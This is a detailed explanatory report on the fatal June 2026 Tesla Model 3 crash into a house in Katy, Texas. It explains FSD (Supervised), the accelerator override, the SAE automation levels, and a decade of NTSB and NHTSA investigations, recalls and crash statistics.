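# The fatal Tesla crash into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and the investigations of it

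## How Tesla's driver assistance works and what the driver must do

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, a Houston suburb, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that determines the probable cause of accidents, reported in a preliminary notice, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. Texas authorities have since charged the driver, Michael Butler, with manslaughter, and Avila's family has sued Tesla, Reuters reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

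Much in the case depends on the meaning of the word "overrode". Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is driver assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human remains responsible for driving. A driver can disengage the software, which switches it off, or override it, which leaves it running but gives the driver's input precedence over its commands. For instance, a driver can override the software to go faster than it otherwise would. During an override, the human may control the car's speed while the software still controls its steering.

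### What Level 2 means

Driving automation is usually rated from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. In SAE International's (2021) plain-language chart, Level 0 features only warn the driver or help for a moment. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. Features at Levels 3 and 4 can drive the car under limited conditions, and a Level 5 feature could drive it under all conditions. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is important because the system performs the whole driving task from Level 3 upwards while it is on, whereas the driver performs part or all of it up to Level 2, according to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

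For the Katy crash, the NTSB relies on the April 2021 edition of SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. Under the definition the agency draws from it, Level 2 "requires the driver to be fully responsible for driving the vehicle" while the system gives continuous assistance with both steering and acceleration or braking. The driver keeps that responsibility however much the software is doing. Ordinary cruise control does not meet the definition because it handles only speed. Automatic emergency braking does not meet it because it acts only for a moment, and under the standard a car at any level may have crash avoidance features.

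A system that can only hold a lane on a motorway and one that can drive across a city are both Level 2 if a human must supervise them throughout, so the level does not measure how much a system can do. Tesla classes both of its systems as Level 2.

### Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) on the same street

Autopilot is the older and simpler product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order vehicle recalls, defined it in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) as using two features at the same time. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

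Suppose a car on Autopilot is travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, and the street ends at a stop sign where the car has to turn right. Autopilot would keep the car in its lane and maintain its speed. According to the *Autosteer* chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, Tesla caps the cruising speed on residential roads at 5 mph above the limit, which here is 35 mph. The chapter describes no function for stopping at a sign or turning at a junction, so the driver must do both. Tesla intends Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear markings, but the cap for residential roads implies that a driver can turn it on elsewhere.

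FSD (Supervised) can stop at a stop sign, turn right and continue towards the destination. The Canadian edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's manual, permits its use on any type of roadway, including residential streets. The software also sets the speed, based on the posted limit, the surrounding traffic and a profile that the driver selects. The default profile, "Sloth", keeps the car at or below the limit, and the fastest is called "Mad Max". Tesla warns that in rare cases the system may fail to slow or stop properly for a sign or a traffic light.

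The difference matters when reading older Autopilot cases. *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), a law professor's post on the Katy crash from Marquette University Law School, describes a 2019 Florida collision in which the driver was using Autopilot on a kind of road Tesla had not designed it for. That criticism does not apply to FSD (Supervised) in Katy, because the system is intended for use on quiet residential streets.

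### The names and the products up to mid-2026

Tesla has changed both names and what comes with a new car. The more capable system was once called Full Self-Driving (Beta). Tesla then replaced "Beta" with "Supervised", which InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* interpreted as emphasizing the driver's task. The writer still heard people casually mention "self-driving Teslas" and doubted that the general public understood what the software does.

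For nearly seven years, Tesla put basic Autopilot on every vehicle (Electrek, 2026). In October 2025 the company left Autosteer out of the new, cheaper Standard versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, InsideEVs reported, and in January 2026 it extended the change to the rest of those two ranges. CBT News described the January change as the end of the Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot packages in the United States and Canada. Buyers who wanted the car to steer itself now had to subscribe to FSD (Supervised) at $99 a month, except on the Model S and Model X, which came with FSD. By mid-2026, a new American Model 3 without a subscription had Traffic-Aware Cruise Control but no automated steering, which makes it a Level 1 car on the SAE scale.

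Accounts of why Tesla discontinued Autopilot differ but are compatible. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought the likely cause was California's threat to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, because the state's motor vehicle department considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. The Marquette article describes Tesla retiring the name after a 2025 jury verdict against the company in the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*. Electrek emphasised revenue, since the loss of free automatic steering pushes buyers towards the subscription.

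Tesla's Irish support page still offered Autopilot as standard equipment in July 2026, but in North America the company has been removing the name from the manual. The section headed "Autopilot Suspension" in an American Model S edition from April 2025 is called "Self-Driving Suspension" in later editions. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* now uses "Self-Driving" for the whole suite and describes Autosteer as available on "select" vehicles.

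Four days after the crash, DaSilva (2026) asserted in *Tesla Driver Tries To Blame Crash On Software* that Butler's car "almost certainly" had no Autopilot. That is too confident for a 2025 Model 3. Existing owners kept the features that came with their purchase, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*, and for most of 2025 those features included Autosteer. Whether the car had Autopilot has little bearing on the crash, though. When a driver enables FSD (Supervised), Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control become unavailable as separate features, so a car running FSD is not "on Autopilot" in the product sense. Butler used both names on the day of the crash, according to Reuters, but the NTSB has identified the system as FSD (Supervised).

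### Which inputs switch the system off

Tesla's Model 3 manual tells the driver, "You are driving Model 3 at all times." The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately, and a cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla has loosened its requirements for holding the wheel. The April 2025 American edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, written for the Model S, called FSD a "hands-on feature" and told drivers to hold the wheel at all times. The June 2026 Canadian edition for the Model 3 instead tells drivers to be ready to take over, and says the car may occasionally prompt them to touch the wheel if the camera cannot see their hands.

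The table sets out what follows from each input, as far as Tesla's documentation allows.

| What the driver does | FSD (Supervised) afterwards | Who steers | Who controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Off | Driver | Driver |
| Presses the right scroll button on the wheel | Off | Driver | Driver |
| Turns the wheel firmly enough to take over | Off | Driver | Driver |
| Applies slight force to the wheel after a reminder | On | System | System |
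| Presses the accelerator | On | System, though it may not hold the lane in a turn | Driver, while the pedal is down |

Other events that switch FSD off include shifting out of Drive, opening a door, unbuckling the seat belt, ignoring repeated reminders to pay attention, and automatic emergency braking. When the system disengages, a chime sounds and an alert appears on the touchscreen.

A light tug on the steering wheel satisfies a reminder, while a firmer one ends automated steering. NHTSA counted 111 Autopilot crashes in which the driver's inputs inadvertently disengaged Autosteer and the car then left the road.

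### Why the accelerator is different

None of the three regional editions lists the accelerator among the inputs that disengage the system. Tesla presents pressing the pedal as a normal way to work with the system. If the car hesitates at a stop sign, the driver may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator", and the American edition of April 2025 mentions using the pedal to raise the speed manually.

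In the European edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, from July 2026, Tesla warns that pressing the accelerator while FSD is active may compromise the system's ability to react. The car may not brake for obstacles or keep its lane position in curves or turns, and it may ignore signs, signals and other road users' right of way. The Canadian edition of June 2026 and the American edition of April 2025 have no such warning. All three list nearly the same driver inputs that disengage FSD, so the European warning probably describes how the software behaves elsewhere too, but that is an inference.

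The car very probably keeps steering itself while the driver holds the accelerator down, at least up to a point. A warning that the system may not hold its lane would make little sense if pressing the pedal had already switched the steering off. The best direct evidence concerns Autopilot and comes from the *Benavides* litigation, in which a 2019 Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. The driver, George McGee, had pressed the accelerator and raised his speed to 62 mph, above the 45 mph to which the cruise control had restricted him. The car "continued to steer" as he did this, "as designed". About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted for no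 recorded reason.

That evidence is limited because it concerns an older car and the simpler product, and McGee never pressed the pedal by more than 20%. The parties agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at 20% but did not settle what happens at 100%. They disputed whether the override had also disabled automatic emergency braking. In Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, the author, who had followed the trial, wrote that he was not certain how FSD responds to the accelerator, but thought that calling the system "overridden" was probably "at least somewhat misleading". Tesla's manual does not distinguish between a light press and a full one.

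Tesla has added to the confusion by using "override" in both senses. The European edition refers readers who want to learn about "overriding (canceling)" FSD to the list of inputs that disengage it, but a few paragraphs later it describes "manually overriding the acceleration control" while FSD is still in control of the car. Journalists have also confused the two. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that the acceleration had "disabled" FSD. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) described the car as "being steered by a human". The NTSB notice supports neither account. It says that the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash and overrode it with the accelerator, and it mentions no steering input.

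Drivers get a message about an override, but only after a delay. Tessie's *APP_w216_driverOverriding*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of Tesla alerts, gives the wording as "Cruise control will not brake", with a line below explaining that the accelerator pedal is pressed. According to Tessie, the message appears after the driver has held the pedal for at least ten seconds. On McGee's older car the delay was six seconds, and after that one visual alert he received no other in the 66 seconds or so before the crash. Both descriptions concern Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Tesla's chapter on FSD describes no message for an accelerator override, so it is unclear whether Butler's car would have displayed this one.

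### A T-junction, worked through

In the earlier street example, suppose FSD (Supervised) is now on and the car is doing 30 mph, 250 feet from the stop sign. The route turns right along a curve with a radius of about 10 metres, which is plausible for a residential corner. If the driver doesn't touch the controls, the system brakes, stops and makes the turn.

Now the driver rests a foot lightly on the accelerator, so that the car slows only to 15 mph. FSD stays on and keeps steering along its planned route, but the driver now controls the speed, so the car may roll past the stop sign. It can probably still get round the corner. At 15 mph, the sideways acceleration (the square of the speed divided by the radius of the turn) would be a little under half of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, which is uncomfortable but well within the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the driver lifts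 off the accelerator before the junction, the system should take back control of the speed. Tesla describes this behaviour for Autosteer, and FSD probably does the same, since it never switched off.

If the driver instead presses the pedal to the floor and keeps it there, the software is still steering, on the best reading of the documents, because nothing in the manual indicates that FSD switches off. It no longer controls the speed, and Tesla does not promise that it will brake for the sign or for anything beyond it. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function, and if it intervened, FSD would disengage. The warning message would come too late to help, because the car covers 250 feet in under six seconds even at a steady 30 mph, and in less time under full acceleration.

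Steering would not help either. Tyres on dry asphalt lose grip at roughly 1 *g* of lateral acceleration, which a car reaches on this corner at about 22 mph. Taking the corner at 30 mph would require 1.8 *g*. At 70 mph, a little below the speed at which the car in Katy hit the house, it would require about 10 *g*, and neither a computer nor a human could steer a road car round it.

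## Federal scrutiny of Tesla's driver assistance since 2016

By June 2026, federal agencies had been examining Tesla's driver assistance for ten years. NHTSA's investigation of the Katy crash was one of 46 special crash investigations it had opened into the technology, according to Condon. The agency was already pursuing two defect investigations of FSD. A defect investigation covers a whole group of vehicles and can lead to a recall. None of NHTSA's defect investigations of the software has centred on a driver pressing the accelerator to the floor, but they did raise the question of how far a carmaker has to allow for drivers' mistakes and misuse, which also matters in the Katy case.

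### Williston, Mountain View and the NTSB's recommendations

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver, who was alone, died.

NHTSA responded with a defect investigation of 43,781 cars. It concluded that the driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, but he did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, less than two minutes earlier, was to raise the cruise control to 74 mph. Automatic emergency braking did not activate either. At the time, carmakers built such systems to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the companies NHTSA asked had designed theirs to brake for a vehicle crossing the road. NHTSA identified no defect in its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), but added that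 this was not a finding that none existed.

The driver's inattention did not by itself rule out a defect. NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court decision, *United States v. General Motors*, under which a risk from owners' misuse can be a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The agency found that Tesla's engineers had anticipated that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and in 2017 it accepted their safeguards as adequate. The main safeguard checked for the driver's hands on the wheel. If the car did not sense them, it displayed an alert, then sounded chimes, and began to slow down about 30 seconds after the first alert.

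The NTSB investigated separately and put more weight on Autopilot's design. The two agencies agreed on what the driver did, but not on whether Tesla had done enough to keep him attentive. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The report says the design of Autopilot contributed because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

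The NTSB can only recommend changes to carmakers, not order them. After the Williston crash, it asked Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems for two changes, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The first was a safeguard to stop drivers from using a system in conditions it was not designed for. At the time, Tesla's manual told owners not to use Autosteer on city streets, but the car let them. The second was better driver monitoring, because a hand on the steering wheel is a poor indication of where the driver is looking. The NTSB also wanted federal agencies to define the data that a car must record about its automation, so that investigators could reconstruct a crash.

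A second fatal crash, in March 2018, led to further recommendations. A Tesla on Autopilot drove off Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing its driver, an Apple engineer named Huang. Autopilot had steered towards the same area days earlier, and Huang had told relatives that this had happened several times, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had also been using his phone at the wheel. Tesla maintained that the crash could have happened only if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". The NTSB's board unanimously attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction.

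This time the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot itself and determine whether its limits, foreseeable misuse and ability to run outside its intended conditions posed an unreasonable risk, as EHS Today's *NTSB Examines Tesla's Autopilot Limitations Following Fatal Crash* reported. The NTSB also asked for a performance standard for driver monitoring and a rule requiring it. It listed insufficient federal oversight of Level 2 systems among the safety issues in the case. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told owners of partially automated cars, "you do not own a self-driving car."

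The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* lists two more Tesla reports, on crashes in Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. The agency concluded from its investigations of Level 2 systems that humans are poor at supervising automation and that drivers are prone to "automation complacency", in which their minds wander or they deliberately do something else. Its recommendation on limiting where a system works is less relevant to the Katy crash because Tesla intends FSD (Supervised) for residential streets.

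### The Autopilot defect investigation

NHTSA (2020) replied to the Mountain View recommendations in June 2020. In August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, it opened a preliminary evaluation much like the one the NTSB had requested. In June 2022, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage that usually comes before a recall.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied video, vehicle logs and event data recorders, which store speed, pedal and brake data from the seconds around a crash. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, plus video and logs for some, so the evidence for those crashes is thinner.

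They set aside 489 crashes for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or the data being too poor. These included 75 crashes involving the beta version of FSD, one of them fatal, so the findings apply to Autopilot, not FSD. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. In one of them, in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child who was getting off a school bus. The frontal crashes included all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was five seconds or more in 59 of them, and over ten seconds in 19. In a sample of 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a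 second before the crash. These drivers had nonetheless satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention.

Another 145 crashes happened on wet or slippery roads, where the car lost its grip and left the lane. In the last 111, which NHTSA labels "inadvertent steering override", the driver disengaged Autosteer by accident and cruise control kept the car moving. In the batch NHTSA studied closely, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. The Katy crash was nearly the reverse, with the driver controlling the speed and the software probably still steering.

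Some press reports of the recall give a lower crash count. Carrier Management (2023) reported that NHTSA had focused on 322 Autopilot crashes, which equals the frontal and steering groups combined and leaves out the crashes on slippery roads.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot could do a great deal but had only weak checks that drivers were paying attention. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused lane-centring and resumed it automatically. The agency thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors tend to use words such as "assist" or "team".

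In 2017 NHTSA accepted Tesla's safeguards against foreseeable misuse. When it closed its second investigation in April 2024, it concluded that such misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. By then the agency had far more crashes to study, in a fleet about 46 times as large.

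### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of the Teslas on US roads according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Tesla accepted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It described the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must intervene as needed to keep the car safe while Autosteer is on, and gave steering, braking, accelerating and using the stalk as examples.

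The remedy was an over-the-air software update from Tesla. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had it by January 2026. Butler's 2025 Model 3 was too new to be part of the recall, but Tesla had been installing the revised software in new cars since 7 December 2023.

In a 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, NHTSA divided the update into five changes and specifically questioned two of them.

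| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's specific concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off while cruise control is still on | An optional setting under which an inadvertent turn of the wheel switches both off, so that the car slows more noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can reverse it, even while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | None |
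| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop paying attention during a journey | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera | None |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the centre screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only | None |

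The letter is part of an inquiry into whether the recall worked, which NHTSA opened the day it closed the Autopilot investigation. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, none with a reported injury. These fell into the same three groups as the earlier crashes. With the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA's test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

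Twenty crashes in a few months among about two million cars do not show that the update failed, because it may have prevented others. A fair test would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. It also asked why the recall did not include two other updates, one to reduce skids on wet roads and one to reduce collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA appears not to have closed this inquiry by December 2026.

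### The investigations of FSD

The first of the two open FSD investigations concerns poor visibility. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view of the road, so Tesla added software to detect the problem. NHTSA alleges that this software fails to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately.

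NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. By March 2026, it had reports of nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

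Tesla started developing an improvement on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. The count of nine is therefore better read as a minimum than as a measure of how often the failure occurs.

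On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million. NHTSA (2026) also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla 13 days after the Katy crash, requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and details of a new way of processing camera data that Tesla had said would eliminate the effects of glare. The investigation appears to have remained open in December 2026, without a recall.

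NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of the reports, FSD allegedly either drove through a red light, occasionally after a complete stop, or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted on the problem there.

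NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, but it is concerned that FSD may do something unexpected too quickly for even an attentive driver to prevent it. The agency therefore asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters when the investigation opened, but it released an FSD update that week, Carrier Management (2025) reported. By December 2025, NHTSA's evidence had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). A year later, the case appears to have still been a preliminary evaluation.

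Both investigations now cover every US Tesla on which FSD has been active, which would include Butler's car. As NHTSA has defined them, neither deals with a driver who overrides the system's speed.

NHTSA has closed some Tesla investigations without a recall. In April 2026 it closed one covering nearly 2.6 million Teslas with "Actually Smart Summon", a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, but they were mostly at low speed, with minor damage and no injuries, and Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA also closed an inquiry into unexpected braking.

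### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla defends its driver assistance partly with statistics. It typically publishes how many miles its cars travel per crash, with and without Autopilot, counting only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered safety device. This comparison has several weaknesses as a measure of safety.

The main bias in comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot is that drivers use it on different roads from those where they drive themselves. Tesla intends basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where cars crash less often per mile than in towns. Suppose that a car crashes once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles in towns, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on highways, cars would travel about 3.6 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.3 million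 without it. Autopilot would look nearly three times as safe only because of where people used it. FSD also works in towns, which should reduce this bias but not remove it, since drivers still choose when to use the system and when to take over.

In 2017, NHTSA calculated from Tesla's data that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. This figure has a related problem. According to a footnote, the rates cover all miles before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before installation, so the calculation also compares partly different sets of cars.

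NHTSA also objected in 2024 that Tesla did not learn about every crash. A car reports a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device has deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer even if they crashed just as often. The agency found Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla. The missing reports don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than a human driver, but they make it hard to defend a precise figure for how much safer or more dangerous it is.

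Outsiders struggle to check the figures because the public versions of the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA omit much of the detail. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) described three more fatal US crashes from such filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

### Robotaxis and the Cybercab

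At the time of the Katy crash, Tesla's value depended heavily on confidence in this software. Elon Musk, its chief executive, was planning to make hundreds of thousands of existing Teslas fully self-driving and to start selling the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Car sales had not fully recovered from boycotts over Musk's politics, and profits had been flat or falling for over a year. Yet Condon reported that in July 2026 Tesla's shares cost 170 times its expected annual earnings, compared with 20 times for the S&P 500. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026), Musk considers driver assistance technology crucial to the company's future.

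Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The NTSB says vehicles without traditional controls typically need an exemption from NHTSA to use public roads. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) noted that the cars lack parts "typically required of all vehicles".

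NHTSA said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine the technical data behind the certification, including how far it depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards do not apply. Hypothetically, a rule about the position of a brake pedal might not apply to a car without one. The audit concerns compliance with those standards, and NHTSA has not alleged a defect in how the Cybercab drives.

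In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a separate complaint, a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. The agency has not yet accepted the allegation and must first decide whether to grant the petition. Cybercabs have no accelerator for a passenger to press, so an override like the one in Katy could not explain any speeding by them.

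## The crash of 19 June 2026 and the conflicting first accounts

On the evening of Friday, 19 June 2026, Michael Butler, 44, was delivering orders for DoorDash, a food delivery service, in his 2025 Tesla Model 3. KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, citing an arrest affidavit, reported that he made what appears to have been his last delivery at about 8:02 p.m. The NTSB puts the crash at about 8:03 p.m., so he had probably been driving for no more than a minute or two since that delivery.

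He was heading east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with one lane in each direction and a 30 mph limit. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light. The sun sets in Houston at about 8:25 p.m. in mid-June, so it was low in the west, behind the car. Glare in the forward cameras, an issue in one of NHTSA's investigations of FSD, is therefore unlikely to explain the crash.

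Court records give the fullest account of the last few hundred yards, though their claims are still allegations in a criminal case. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that Butler had switched FSD back on after the delivery and pressed the accelerator near a stop sign, which carried the car through the junction. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the car then signalled for a left turn into Park Brush Lane and the steering wheel began to turn left, but the driver pressed the accelerator again, the wheel turned right and the car continued towards the end of the street.

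Rose Hollow Lane ends at Blooming Park Lane, where drivers have to turn right. Security camera footage shows the car going straight on. Sgt. Alex Turman of the Harris County Sheriff's Office told Covering Katy News that the car had failed to turn right, whereas the court records describe an abandoned left turn. The two accounts are compatible because they refer to different junctions, and the car missed both turns.

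After the junction, the car hit the kerb, crossed the lawn and part of a driveway, and went through the brick front of a house at more than 70 mph. Its speed was 73 mph, according to Tesla and the court records, and a car at that speed has nearly six times as much energy as it does at 30 mph. A neighbour at a child's birthday party guessed that it had passed at 60 to 70 mph, according to KPRC's *Harris County woman killed after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home, investigators say* (2026). Another witness thought the driver was screaming. That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that he had passed out, but a glimpse of someone in a speeding car is weak evidence.

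### The people in the house

Martha Avila had lived with her daughter's family for 11 years and looked after the couple's three children. The family was preparing dinner, and her son-in-law, Justin Barbour, said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Tesla says driver overrode autopilot before crashing into Texas home, killing grandmother* (2026) that she had gone to the front playroom to get something from a small refrigerator. The car hit her there and continued into the kitchen, which Barbour had left moments earlier. "Our kitchen's totaled; nobody would have survived," he said.

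Avila's daughter, Jennifer Barbour, told CBS News that she was speaking to a 911 operator when the family saw her mother under the rubble (*Daughter recalls finding her mom "under the rubble"*, 2026). An air ambulance took Avila to hospital, where she died. Justin Barbour injured his neck, back and shoulders, according to the family's lawsuit. Rescuers had to pull Butler from the car, and he went to hospital with minor injuries.

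Early reports disagree about the address. The Precinct 5 Constable's Office, a local police force, placed the crash in the 21300 block of Rose Hollow Lane at about 8:30 p.m., according to ABC13 Houston's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026). The sheriff's office placed the house on Blooming Park Lane, and Sheriff Ed Gonzalez later specified the 1900 block. The house is on Blooming Park Lane, as the sheriff's office said, just beyond where Rose Hollow Lane runs into it. The car was travelling on Rose Hollow Lane.

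Accounts also differed on where Avila died and how old she was. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy crash* reported that she had died at the scene, but the sheriff's office said she died in hospital. ABC13 in Houston and ABC's Los Angeles station initially gave her age as 71. The sheriff's office and most other reports give it as 76, and ABC13 did too by July.

### From the driver's statement to the headlines

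Before 11 p.m. on the night of the crash, ABC13 reported, citing the constable's office, that the driver said he had the Tesla on autopilot. In a statement the next day, the sheriff's office said that, according to Butler, an "automated driving assistance system" was engaged, but it did not name a product. It added that he showed no signs of intoxication and was cooperating.

Electrek's *Tesla driver says it was on Autopilot before fatal Texas home crash* noted on 20 June that neither office had specified whether Butler meant Autopilot or FSD, and that investigators had not confirmed his account. When asked whether the automated features were in use, Turman replied, "We're digging into that." He said investigators were still trying to determine what part the driver's control of the car had played.

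Many news reports were less careful about the source of the claim that the system was engaged. ABC13's article attributed it to the driver, but the page's summary described a Tesla that crashed "while it was on autopilot, investigators say". KPRC's opening sentence attributed the claim to investigators, and only a later paragraph explained that they were repeating what Butler had told them.

By 22 June the national press had repeated the claim in several forms. Hoyos (2026), in the Fox News article *Tesla in autopilot mode left roadway and crashed into home*, attributed the story to "officials" in the headline and wrote of a "rogue Tesla", but said further down that the information came from Butler. Chen (2026) gave no attribution in the headline of *Tesla in autopilot crashed into Texas home, killing one*. The Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Top auto regulator opens special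 probe* (2026) began with a Tesla "using an automated driving feature". Several paragraphs later, it attributed this to the driver and said it was unclear what role, if any, the technology had played.

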